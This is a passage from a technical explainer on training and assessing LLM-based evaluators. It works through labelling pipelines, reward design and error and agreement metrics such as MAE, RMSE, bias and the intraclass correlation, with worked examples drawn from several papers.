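These gains are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about expert scoring because GPT-4 supplied the training scores, and the test scores came from both GPT-4 and people. The training set was also about eighteen times as large as the one in the next example. The results don't show how much a squared-error loss would help a team with a few hundred scores from clinicians, though in theory the extra information about distance should help most when the dataset is small.

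### Public-Evaluator, trained mainly on another model's scores

Public-Evaluator, the public health evaluator described earlier, uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Its input contains the question, a reference answer and its reasoning, the answer to be scored and its reasoning, and the rubric. It outputs a structured block with a whole-number score and a short explanation for each of the six dimensions.

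In that block, each score comes before its explanation. Since a language model writes from left to right, the explanation of an accuracy score cannot influence that score, although it can influence the scores for later dimensions. Public-Evaluator's explanations therefore justify scores it has already given, though they may help a reader check its work. TRACT and REAL put the explanation before the score.

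Yan and colleagues trained the evaluator with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, the setting they report for a companion question-answering model, the correction has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of that number. This makes training possible on modest hardware and limits how much a small dataset can change the model's existing behavior.

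The training set has 5,422 scored answers. With eight answers per update and two passes through the data (two epochs), training takes only about 1,356 updates. The paper sets aside 5,100 questions for building the evaluator, so the 322 extra answers must either repeat some of those questions or use questions from elsewhere in the benchmark. The second possibility would matter if those questions came from the benchmark's test set.

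Ten language models wrote the answers, so that the evaluator would not learn to reward one model's style. However, 51% of the answers came from Qwen models, and the evaluator is also a Qwen model. Qwen3-Max wrote nearly a tenth of the answers and was the main source of the scores. If Qwen3-Max gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own, using answers from other models won't remove that bias from the labels.

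To label each answer, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 first scored it separately. If their scores were close, Qwen's became the label. If not, GPT-5 scored the answer too, and whichever of the first two was close to GPT-5 supplied the label. If neither was, the answer went to a human expert. Two sets of scores counted as close if they differed by at most 2 points on every dimension and their averages differed by at most 1.5 points. The table shows the procedure for one dimension, assuming the models agree on the other five.

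| Qwen3-Max | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | Not needed | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | Set by a human expert |

The paper describes the GPT-5 step in two incompatible ways. The version above is from its appendix. The algorithm in the main text requires GPT-5 to match one of the earlier scores exactly, so it would send the second row to a human. Exact matches on all six dimensions would be rare, so the appendix probably describes the actual procedure. However, the appendix doesn't specify which score to use when GPT-5's score is close to both earlier ones, as when Qwen gives 5, DeepSeek gives 8 and GPT-5 gives 6.

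Qwen3-Max supplied 85.4% of the final labels, DeepSeek 3.7% and human reviewers 10.9%, so Public-Evaluator mostly imitates Qwen3-Max. Its scores are about as far from the experts' as Qwen3-Max's are (an MAE of 1.43 against 1.48), which is useful for a model small enough to run locally. But the human reviewers saw only answers on which the models disagreed. If Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek both gave a 9 to outdated advice, the 9 went into the training set without a human check. Scores from independent experts were used only for testing, on 100 answers.

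### How much the agreement filter helps

Yan and colleagues argue that keeping Qwen's score only when DeepSeek agrees with it halves the variance of the label errors. They assume that each model's score is the true score plus a normally distributed error, and that the two errors are independent and have the same variance σ². Under those assumptions, the claim holds only as the allowed difference between the two scores approaches zero.

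To see why, split Qwen's error into two parts:

Qwen's error = average of the two models' errors + half the difference between their scores

Each part has a variance of σ²/2, and the two are independent. Requiring agreement limits only the second part. If the models had to agree perfectly, the second part would be zero and the variance would be σ²/2, the value given in the paper. With a tolerance of 2 points, some of the second part remains.

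The paper puts the share of accepted answers at about 85%. For a normal distribution, that means accepting differences within 1.44 standard deviations of zero. Cutting off a normal distribution at ±*c* leaves this share of its variance:

1 − 2*c* φ(*c*) / *P* = 1 − (2 × 1.44 × 0.1416) / 0.85 = 0.52

Here φ(*c*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *c*, and *P* is the share of labels accepted. The variance of the accepted labels is therefore 0.5σ² + 0.52 × 0.5σ² = 0.76σ², a reduction of 24%. The same formula can be used to calculate how strict the filter would have to be to nearly halve the variance.

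| Share of answers accepted | Remaining label variance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.88σ² | 12% |
| 85% | 0.76σ² | 24% |
| 50% | 0.57σ² | 43% |
| 20% | 0.51σ² | 49% |

The paper also estimates that the whole procedure lowers the average label variance by 42.5%, to 0.575σ², assuming that labels for the remaining 15% of answers still have variance σ². Replacing the paper's 0.5σ² with 0.76σ² gives 0.85 × 0.76σ² + 0.15σ² = 0.80σ², a reduction of about 20%.

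Even 24% is probably too high for a single dimension. An answer passes only if the models are close on all six dimensions, so they must be close on each one more than 85% of the time. If disagreements on the six dimensions were independent, the models would be close on each one about 97% of the time, and the variance would fall by only 8%. Disagreements probably tend to occur together, so the reduction would be between 8% and 24%. The true acceptance rate is also slightly below 85%, because Qwen's share of the labels includes some that GPT-5 decided, but this changes the result by only a few points.

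The filter is more useful for finding bad labels than for improving the ones it accepts. In the single-dimension calculation, Qwen's scores for the rejected 15% have an error variance of about 2.4σ², three times that of the accepted scores, so it makes sense to have experts review those answers.

If the aim is only to reduce random error, averaging the two models' scores would halve the variance for every answer. Yan and colleagues wanted whole-number labels, which suit ordinary text training. A squared-error loss also works with fractional labels such as 7.5, so a team using RAFT or one of its successors could train on averages.

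All these figures assume that the models make independent errors. Suppose half of each model's error variance comes from mistakes they share. Filtering at 85% acceptance then reduces the total variance by 12%, because it doesn't reduce the shared half. Averaging doesn't reduce it either. If both models score every answer one point too high, they agree perfectly and every label is a point too high. This is a serious concern because the LLM judges in the riddle benchmark often made the same mistakes.

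### TheraJudge, trained on human ratings

In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) started from human ratings instead. Their evaluator, TheraJudge, uses a 1-to-5 scale to score replies to people seeking mental health support on seven dimensions, including safety and empathy. They split 10,000 human-annotated conversations into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing, so that similar situations would not appear in both sets.

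The base model is Qwen2.5-7B, and the method is group-based reinforcement learning. For each conversation, the model produces sixteen outputs. Training gives each output a reward, compares it with the rest of the group, and makes the better ones more likely. One part of the reward penalises badly formatted output, such as a missing dimension. The other part is meant to reflect the quality of the scores, and the paper prints it as

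reward = Σ *w*ₖ × *y*ₖ

where *y*ₖ is the score that the evaluator predicts for dimension *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that dimension. Empathy has the largest weight (0.25) and safety the next largest (0.20).

The human ratings do not appear in this formula. The weights add up to 1, so an evaluator that gives a reply 5 on all seven dimensions earns the maximum reward of 5, however bad the reply is. If the human raters gave the reply 2 on every dimension, an evaluator that matched them exactly would earn only 2. Training on this reward alone would teach the model to give every reply the highest score.

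That can't be what happened, because identical scores would give an ICC near zero, and TheraJudge's reported ICCs are high. The human ratings must have entered the reward somehow, perhaps through a penalty for the distance between the predicted and human scores. The appendix mentions only "rubric-based reward signals", which doesn't explain how the ratings were used. Anyone reproducing the method should look for the actual reward in the released code rather than rely on the printed formula.

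The reported errors favour reinforcement learning. The untrained model had an RMSE of 1.17, supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 0.96, and TheraJudge reached 0.82. Supervised fine-tuning removed about a third of the mean squared error, and reinforcement learning removed about 27% of what was left. Without knowing the reward, it is hard to say why reinforcement learning helped. If the reward was based on distance from the written scores, the gain contrasts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that such a reward hardly helped. One possible reason for the difference is that TheraJudge gives seven scores at once, so its sixteen outputs would seldom all receive the same reward.

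The effect of group size is less clear than Rahman and colleagues suggest. They tried groups of 4, 8 and 16 and describe the improvement as monotonic, but the average ICC was lowest with groups of 8. They attribute this dip to a temporary valley in training. Differences of this size could also be chance variation between training runs, and only repeated runs would show whether they are.

### Expert labels and a division of labour

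The video company Kuaishou asks viewers why they like or dislike a livestream, and it built an evaluator to decide whether each written reason is good enough to use in its recommendation system. In *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026), experts scored examples from 1 to 4 on six dimensions, such as specificity and whether the livestream supports the stated reason, and gave each example an overall score. The examples included real responses, reasons written by various models, and reasons that had been deliberately damaged, for instance by adding an invented detail. Damaged examples are useful because some serious faults may be too rare in ordinary data for an evaluator to learn to penalise them.

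The table gives the MAE against expert scores on a held-out test set with no livestream hosts in common with the training data.

| Evaluator | Specificity | Support from the livestream | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained small model | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Trained to give all scores in one pass | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Six trained specialists | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Six specialists and a senior reviewer | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
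| Difference between experts | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Training on expert labels cut the overall error by 40%. Public-Evaluator's training, mostly on labels from another model, cut its error by about 18%. The tasks and scales differ too much for a fair comparison of the two kinds of label, but the Kuaishou result shows that a model with only 0.5 billion parameters can learn a good deal from experts on a narrow task.

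Each specialist is a model trained to score one dimension and report its evidence. Another model, the senior reviewer, turns the six reports into an overall score. It was trained on the experts' own dimension scores and evidence. It also follows a fixed rule that limits the overall score to 2 if a response scores 1 or 2 on relevance, safety, support from the livestream or consistency with the viewer's like or dislike. The reviewer therefore has to reject a response with five 4s and a 1 for support, even though its scores average 3.5.

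Adding the reviewer lowered the overall error from 0.29 to 0.20 without changing the specialists' scores. Nearly a third of the original 0.29 therefore came from how the system combined its judgements. A team whose evaluator does well on separate dimensions but poorly on overall quality could try a better way of combining the scores before collecting more labels.

The improvement requires seven model calls per response instead of one. Kuaishou uses the single-pass evaluator to decide within moments whether a viewer earns a small reward, and the slower system to select training data. The slower system's error is still well above the 0.12 difference between experts, which the paper calls an upper bound on agreement. The true limit on agreement is probably higher, because the 0.12 includes both experts' errors.

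## Measuring the size of the error with MAE, RMSE and bias

Kuaishou's slower evaluator had a mean absolute error of 0.20 on a four-point scale. If it gives whole-number scores, it could be one point off on a fifth of the responses, or three points off on one response in fifteen. Bias and RMSE help distinguish such cases.

All of these measures start from the signed error, which is the evaluator's score minus the reference score. If *e*ᵢ is the signed error on item *i* and there are *n* items, then

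bias = Σ *e*ᵢ / *n*

MAE = Σ |*e*ᵢ| / *n*

MSE = Σ *e*ᵢ² / *n*

RMSE = √MSE

MSE is in squared points, which mean little to a reader, and taking the root turns it back into points.

To see how much of the MSE comes from bias, write each error as the bias *b* plus a remainder *d*ᵢ. Its square is *b*² + 2*b d*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ². The remainders average zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over items, which leaves

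MSE = bias² + variance of the errors

Removing bias often lowers the RMSE less than people expect, because the bias is squared in the MSE. An evaluator with a bias of 1 and an RMSE of 2 has an MSE of 4, and only 1 of that comes from bias. Subtracting 1 from every score would lower the RMSE to √3, or about 1.73.

### Typical misses and large ones

The same algebra works for the absolute errors. Their average is the MAE and their squares are the same as before, so

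MSE = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

The squared RMSE equals the squared MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors. A variance can't be negative, so the MAE never exceeds the RMSE, and the two are equal only when every error is the same size. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (Brassington, 2017) uses this identity to explain why a few outliers affect RMSE so strongly.

If an evaluator scores ten answers and misses each by 1 point, its MAE and RMSE are both 1. If it instead gets nine answers exactly right and misses the tenth by 10 points, its MAE is still 1, but its RMSE is √(100/10) ≈ 3.16. That is the highest RMSE possible with ten items and an MAE of 1, because RMSE can be at most √*n* times the MAE. As a benchmark, RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE when errors are unbiased and normally distributed.

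*Quantify unmet medical need across the disease landscape* compares a language model's ratings of diseases with experts' ratings. For the duration of a disease, the MAE was 0.475 and the RMSE 0.798, a ratio of 1.68, which suggests that most ratings were close and a few were far off. For adverse events, the MAE was 1.400 and the RMSE 1.585, a ratio of 1.13, and a statistical test showed that the model's ratings were consistently off in one direction. Shifting every rating by a constant would probably help with adverse events, but for duration it would make more sense to read the few worst ratings.

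Public-Evaluator has an MAE of 1.43 and an MSE of 4.13, so its RMSE is 2.03, about 1.4 times the MAE. Its rubric makes some very large errors likely, because a wrong verdict on whether a multiple-choice answer is accurate shifts the score by ten points.

### Offset, compression and scatter

Suppose experts give five answers scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and three evaluators score the same answers.

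| Evaluator | Scores | Errors | Bias | MAE | RMSE | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Offset |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | +2, +1, 0, −1, −2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.41 | Compression |
| C | 2, 2, 5, 8, 8 | +1, −1, 0, +1, −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.89 | Scatter |

C has the smallest error on both measures, but A and B are easier to correct. A's scores would match the expert scores exactly after subtracting 1 from each, and B's would match after doubling each score's distance from 5. No correction of this kind improves C, because its errors don't follow a straight line. Real evaluators usually have all three faults at once, and stretching compressed scores also magnifies their scatter.

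To measure the three faults separately, fit a straight line that predicts the evaluator's scores from the reference scores. The MSE then splits into three parts:

MSE = bias² + (1 − slope)² × variance of the reference scores + variance around the line

The reference scores have a variance of 8. B's line has a slope of 0.5, so compression accounts for 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is all of B's MSE. C's line has a slope of 0.9, so its MSE of 0.80 consists of 0.08 from compression and 0.72 from scatter.

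Robeson and Willmott (2023), in *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components*, split the MAE instead. They divide each item's absolute error among the bias, the line's distance from the reference score (after removing bias) and the evaluator's distance from the line, in proportion to their sizes. For C, this attributes 0.22 of the 0.80 MAE (27%) to compression, compared with 10% of the MSE. They argue that squaring exaggerates the scatter, which may be true, but their shares depend on a weighting rule they chose, while the MSE split follows from algebra alone.

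Noise in the expert scores can make a good evaluator's scores look compressed. An answer with an unusually high reference score probably owes part of that score to luck, so even a perfect evaluator would tend to score it lower. With three experts, a true-score variance of 1 and the same noise as in the earlier noise-floor example, a perfect evaluator's slope would be about 0.82. Stretching its scores to bring the slope up to 1 would make them less accurate.

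Some real evaluators are a mild form of A. In *A condition-aware retrieval-augmented decision support framework for tomato cultivation management*, an LLM judge scored answers 0.42 points higher than two experts did on a ten-point scale, but it ranked the five systems in the same order. Bias alone is little help in detecting the other two faults, since B and C both have a bias of zero. *MEDIC* (Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) cites small mean differences between its judge and clinicians as a sign that the judge tracks expert judgement. B would pass that test even though it gives the worst answer a 3 and the best a 7.

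In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small open-weight models score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B had an MAE of 27.71 and a bias of +23.04. MAE is the overscoring plus the underscoring, and bias is the overscoring minus the underscoring. The overscoring is therefore half the sum of MAE and bias, 25.4 points, and the underscoring is half their difference, 2.3 points. So 92% of the error came from scores that were too high. Dividing bias by MAE gives 83%, which understates this share. For Qwen2.5-7B, with an MAE of 18.64 and a bias of +9.54, the share was 76%.

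### Beating a constant guess

An evaluator that gives every answer the experts' mean score can't tell good answers from bad ones. Its errors are the experts' deviations from their mean, so its RMSE equals the standard deviation (SD) of their scores. In the five-item example, that is √8 = 2.83, and all three evaluators do far better. But if the reference scores had an SD of 0.8, an evaluator with an RMSE of 0.9 would do worse than one that always gave the mean, even though 0.9 may look good on a ten-point scale. For MAE, the best constant score is the experts' median.

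The comparison is easy to express as a single number:

skill = 1 − MSE / variance of the reference scores

This is the R² from the discussion of rater noise. It is 0.875 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.90 for C. A value of zero means no better than the constant, and a negative value means worse.

Correlation with the human scores limits how much a straight-line correction can reduce a judge's RMSE. At a correlation of *r*, the lowest possible RMSE is √(1 − *r*²) times the SD of the human scores. Tiwari's two judges had correlations of 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human score, so even with the best correction for leniency and compression, their RMSE would be only about 4% and 6% lower than that of a constant guess. At 0.69, the median correlation in the healthcare review described earlier, it would be 28% lower.

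Dividing the MAE by the length of the scale (5 points for a 0–5 scale, but only 4 for a 1–5 scale) does not solve the problem of narrow ranges. On the 0–5 scale in the grading-scale study by Li and colleagues, chatbot answers had the lowest normalised MAE of the six benchmarks (0.085), while toxicity had 0.130. Yet the intraclass correlation was much lower for chatbot answers (0.517) than for toxicity (0.862). As the researchers point out, the average gap can stay small even when an evaluator misses the differences between items. Dividing the RMSE by the SD of the reference scores would be a better guide, because it compares the evaluator's error with that of the constant guess.

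### How the metric shapes the evaluator

The median is the single guess that minimizes absolute error because equal numbers of scores lie on each side of it, so moving the guess either way adds at least as much error as it removes. The mean minimizes squared error because the signed errors around it sum to zero.

The difference can produce strange results when the data are skewed. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and always gave the correct expected value for the day. Another always said 0.05. The constant forecaster had a lower MAE (0.96 versus 0.97) but a higher MSE (7.61 versus 5.07). Most of the values were small and a few were huge, so the median was less than half the mean. When a forecaster who also knew the process gave the median instead,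 the MAE fell to 0.86.

The same problem arises when an evaluator can't detect a fault that experts see. Suppose experts give 70% of a certain kind of answer a score of 9, and give the other 30%, which contain a subtle dosing error, a score of 2. An evaluator that can't detect the error has to score all of these answers alike.

| Score given to every answer | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (the median) | 2.10 | 3.83 |
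| 6.9 (the mean) | 2.94 | 3.21 |

A team that picks its evaluator by MAE will prefer the one that gives 9, while a team that uses RMSE will prefer the one that gives 6.9. Neither is a good evaluator. With a pass mark of 7, the first lets every dangerous answer through and the second blocks every answer, including the sound ones. Training with squared error and then keeping the version with the lowest MAE trains the evaluator for one aim and selects it for the other.

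### Averaging over dimensions

When an evaluator scores several dimensions, averaging their RMSEs can give a different result from averaging their MSEs and taking the root. Suppose one evaluator has RMSEs of 1 and 3 on two dimensions, and another has 2.1 on both. The first has the lower average RMSE, 2.0 against 2.1. But its average MSE is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the root of that is 2.24, which is higher than the second evaluator's 2.1. MAE avoids this problem because averaging it across dimensions gives the same result as computing it over all the scores at once, as long as every dimension covers the same number of items.

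This probably explains an oddity in the results of Yan and colleagues. Public-Evaluator has a lower MSE than GPT-5 mini (4.130 vs. 4.162) but a higher RMSE (1.956 vs. 1.943). *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) notes that taking a square root never changes the order of two models, so the RMSEs can't all be the square roots of the MSEs beside them. The root of 4.130, for example, is 2.032. In 13 of the table's 15 rows, the printed RMSE is lower than the root of the MSE, as it would be if the researchers had averaged the RMSEs of the six dimensions. If they did, GPT-5 mini's errors are somewhat more uneven across dimensions than Public-Evaluator's.

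The RMSE values in the other two rows, for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, do match the square root of the MSE, so the RMSE column seems to mix two calculations. DeepSeek-R1 has a lower MSE than Qwen3-32B (4.35 against 4.52) but a higher printed RMSE (2.086 against 2.077). The MSE column is therefore safer to use. The paper also says that Public-Evaluator has the lowest MAE, but in the table Qwen-Plus is lower by 0.004 points, which is too small a difference to matter.

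### Rubrics with unequal steps

All these measures treat the steps on the scale as equal in size. Suppose a rubric defines 1 as "could injure a patient", 2 as "wrong but harmless", 4 as "good" and 5 as "excellent". Giving a 2 to an answer that deserves a 1 is much more serious than giving a 5 to one that deserves a 4, but both count as an error of 1.

One response is to report how often the evaluator matches the experts exactly and how often it comes within one level. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge scored 135 examples on a five-level scale. It matched the experts' combined score 66.7% of the time and came within one level 98.5% of the time. That means 90 exact matches, 43 misses by one level and two larger misses, so the MAE would be between 0.35 and 0.38. The counts contain more information than the average, and they don't assume that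 the levels are equally spaced. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports both rates together with ordinal Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure based on the order of the scores.

Agreement within one point is easy when scores bunch together. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge came within a point of the average score from sixteen experts in most cases. But both the judge and the experts scored near the top of a 1–5 scale, so an evaluator that always answered 5 might have done about as well.

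A team that wants to keep using MAE can test whether the spacing between levels matters. It could give the five levels values of 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10 to reflect how harmful each kind of answer is, then recalculate the MAE. If the same evaluator has the lowest MAE with both sets of values, the assumption of equal steps makes little difference to the choice.

### Limits of agreement

An average error doesn't tell a user how far off the next score might be. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed a range that should contain about 95% of the differences if they are roughly normal:

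limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × SD of the errors

Bland and Altman compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. On 17 people, the readings had a correlation of 0.94 and an average difference of only 2.1 litres per minute. But the limits of agreement ran from about −80 to +76 litres per minute, which was too wide for clinical use. They recommend deciding what limits would be acceptable before collecting the data, so that the results can't influence the decision.

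*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review, describes a similar case in which a language model rated the quality of 28 guidelines on drug monitoring and scored them 12.5% higher on average than human appraisers did. The intraclass correlation was 0.753, but the limits of agreement ran from −30.6% to 55.5%. Those limits imply that the differences had an SD of about 22%, so correcting the bias would lower the RMSE only from about 25% to 22%. The limits are also rough because they come from only 28 guidelines. By Bland and Altman's formula, the upper limit could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 70%.

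Bland and Altman also plot each difference against the average of the two scores. For evaluator B, the points would fall on a straight line from +2 for the worst answer to −2 for the best. B's limits of ±3.1 don't show that pattern, so its errors look random. Errors in whole-number scores on a short scale are often lopsided. When they are, the range containing the middle 95% of the observed errors is a better summary than the formula.

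Limits of agreement also help catch reporting mistakes, because they should be centred on the bias. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports a bias of about 0.28, with the language model scoring higher than people, but its limits of −2.1 and 1.62 have a midpoint of −0.24. The most likely explanation is that the limits come from subtracting the scores in the opposite order.

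### The argument over MAE and RMSE

Earth scientists have argued about MAE and RMSE for twenty years. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, called RMSE an inappropriate measure of average error because it depends on how much the errors vary in size and on the square root of the number of errors, as well as on their average size. In 2017, they and Scott Robeson added in the magazine Eos that RMSE can rise while MAE falls, and urged scientists to stop reporting RMSE as an average error.

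RMSE is not the average size of the errors, and people who read it that way will think a model is worse than it is. The objection to RMSE based on sample size is weaker. The square root of *n* sets the upper limit on RMSE for a given MAE, but duplicating every item in a test set doubles *n* and leaves the RMSE unchanged.

Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, defended RMSE as the better measure for normally distributed errors, but recommended using a combination of metrics. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that both sides of the debate left out the underlying theory. The model that makes the observed data most probable is the one with the lowest MSE if errors are normal, or the one with the lowest MAE if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values.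 On this view, the choice of metric should depend on how the errors are distributed.

Brassington favours MAE for noisy data, partly because it varies less from sample to sample than RMSE does. Some of that advantage comes from MAE being the smaller number. With 100 normally distributed errors, the standard error of MAE is about 7.6% of its value and that of RMSE about 7.1%, so RMSE is slightly more precise in relative terms, though a few outliers are enough to reverse this.

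Hodson's criterion suits a scientist looking for the most probable model. For an evaluator, the harm done by wrong scores seems a better basis for choosing a measure. If one six-point error does about as much harm as six one-point errors, MAE is the right measure. If it does much more harm, as when the scores decide which answers patients see, RMSE is better, and the share of scores that are off by three points or more may be even more useful. When only the average over many answers matters, bias matters most because random errors largely cancel.

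Hodson warns that reporting both MAE and RMSE can confuse readers when the evidence clearly favours one. For evaluators, reporting both along with the bias still seems worthwhile, because the gap between MAE and RMSE shows whether large misses are common. The team should choose in advance which of the two it will use to select a model.

The answers with the largest misses are also worth reading, since the expert's score may be wrong. Suppose an evaluator has an MAE of 0.8 and an RMSE of 1.0 on 100 answers, each scored by one expert. If the expert had mistyped a 10 as a 1 on an answer that the evaluator correctly scored 10, the MAE would rise to 0.89 and the RMSE to 1.35.

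## Measuring agreement with the intraclass correlation

An average miss of 0.8 points is small when expert scores range from 1 to 9, but large when they all fall between 4 and 6. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) accounts for this by comparing the disagreement between raters with the real differences between items. Its several forms can give very different results. In *Intraclass Correlations*, Shrout and Fleiss (1979) applied six forms to the same 24 ratings of six targets by four judges and got values from 0.17 to 0.91.

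### Splitting the variance

Suppose *k* raters each score the same *n* items. To compare an evaluator with a reference score, put the reference scores in one column and the evaluator's scores in another, so that *k* is 2. The ICC treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + residual

The item effect is how far an item lies above or below the average. The rater effect is a rater's general leniency or severity. The residual is everything else, including random error and a rater's particular liking for one answer.

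Three quantities called mean squares measure the variation from each source:

*I* = *k* × Σ (item mean − overall mean)² / (*n* − 1)

*R* = *n* × Σ (rater mean − overall mean)² / (*k* − 1)

*E* = Σ residual² / ((*n* − 1)(*k* − 1))

Statistical software often labels *E* "MSE", but it is not the mean squared error of the previous section.

Noise makes item means and rater means differ even when the items are equally good and the raters equally strict, so *I* and *R* both contain some residual variance. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive what each mean square estimates. *E* estimates the residual variance, *I* estimates *k* times the item variance plus the residual variance, and *R* estimates *n* times the rater variance plus the residual variance. Subtracting *E* therefore removes the noise:

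item variance ≈ (*I* − *E*) / *k*

rater variance ≈ (*R* − *E*) / *n*

The consistency ICC is the item variance divided by the sum of the item and residual variances. The absolute-agreement ICC adds the rater variance to that sum, so an offset between the raters lowers it. In terms of the mean squares,

ICC(C,1) = (*I* − *E*) / (*I* + (*k* − 1)*E*)

ICC(A,1) = (*I* − *E*) / (*I* + (*k* − 1)*E* + *k*(*R* − *E*)/*n*)

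Evaluator C from the previous section gave 2, 2, 5, 8 and 8 to answers that experts scored 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The item means are 1.5, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 8.5, and their squared distances from the overall mean of 5 add up to 37, so *I* = 2 × 37 / 4 = 18.5. Both columns average 5, so *R* is 0. The scores differ by one point on four answers, which leaves eight residuals of half a point, so *E* = 8 × 0.25 / 4 = 0.5. The consistency ICC is then 18 / 19 = 0.947, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 18 / 18.8 = 0.957.

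| Evaluator | Fault | *I* | *R* | *E* | ICC(C,1) | ICC(A,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Offset | 20 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.952 |
| B | Compression | 11.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.833 |
| C | Scatter | 18.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.957 |

A scores every answer one point too high, which doesn't change its consistency ICC. The error lowers its absolute-agreement ICC by only 0.048, because one point is small next to the eight-point gap between the best and worst answers. B compresses its scores, which lowers both ICCs much more.

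For B and C, the absolute form is higher than the consistency form, even though it counts an extra source of disagreement. This happens because the estimate of rater variance subtracts *E*. Noise usually makes two raters' averages over five items differ a little. C's average happens to match the experts' exactly, so *R* is 0, although noise alone would be expected to make it about 0.5. The estimated rater variance is therefore (0 − 0.5) / 5 = −0.1, and a negative number in the denominator raises the ratio. A real variance can't be negative, so the sensible reading is that C has no detectable offset and both forms are about 0.95. The adjustment shrinks as the number of items grows, and with 500 items it would be negligible.

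### Forms and labels

Two sets of labels for the forms of the intraclass correlation are in common use. Shrout and Fleiss number the forms, while McGraw and Wong (1996) use A for absolute agreement and C for consistency.

| Shrout–Fleiss | McGraw–Wong | Offset between raters | When it suits an evaluator study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | Mixed in with the noise | One expert's score, when different experts score different items |
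| ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | Lowers the ICC | Evaluator against experts, when the scores will be used as they stand |
| ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | No effect | Evaluator against experts, when only comparisons between items matter |
| ICC(1,*k*) | ICC(*k*) | Mixed in with the noise | Mean of *k* experts, when different experts score different items |
| ICC(2,*k*) | ICC(A,*k*) | Lowers the ICC | Mean of *k* experts, when severity matters |
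| ICC(3,*k*) | ICC(C,*k*) | No effect | Mean of *k* experts who all score every item |

The Shrout–Fleiss labels combine two choices. ICC(2,1) assumes that the raters are a random sample from a larger group and counts their offsets as error. ICC(3,1) assumes that the raters are fixed, meaning they are the only ones of interest, and leaves their offsets out. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark) reports that methodological articles still confuse the two choices, and argues that researchers should seldom if ever treat raters as fixed. Whether raters are random or fixed makes little practical difference in an evaluator study where each rater scores each item once, because Liljequist and colleagues show that both assumptions lead to the same two formulas. The choice between the formulas depends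 on whether offsets should count as error.

The forms that end in *k* describe the average of *k* ratings:

ICC(C,*k*) = (*I* − *E*) / *I*

ICC(A,*k*) = (*I* − *E*) / (*I* + (*R* − *E*)/*n*)

Average-rating forms of the ICC can be very high even when individual raters are unreliable. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. ICC(2,1) was 0.31 and ICC(3,*k*) was 0.99. Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because averaging 265 ratings removes nearly all the noise. The average forms are useful for describing an expert panel, but in a table with one column for the reference and one for the evaluator, they measure the reliability of the two columns' average, which nobody intends to use. The average form would raise B's consistency ICC from 0.80 to 0.89 without any change in its scores.

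Calculating one ICC for the evaluator and the individual experts together can also overstate how well the evaluator agrees with the experts. The three experts in the first section's rater table have a consistency ICC of 0.89. If a fourth rater gives every answer a 6, its ICC with the experts' average is 0. The single-rating ICC for all four raters is still 0.60, and the average-rating ICC is 0.86, because most of the agreement is between the experts.

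### The spread of the items

The ICC changes with how much the items' scores differ, even if the evaluator's errors stay the same. Suppose C makes the same errors (+1, −1, 0, +1, −1) on five answers that experts score 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6. Its scores are now 5, 3, 5, 7 and 5. The MAE is still 0.8 and *E* is still 0.5, but *I* falls from 18.5 to 2.5, and the consistency ICC falls from 0.947 to 2 / 3 = 0.667.

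The ICC is just as easy to raise, by adding answers that are easy to score. Suppose the narrow set also included a blank answer, which the experts and C both score 0, and a copy of the reference answer, which they both score 10. The consistency ICC would rise from 0.667 to 0.964, although C would be no better at judging the five harder answers already in the set.

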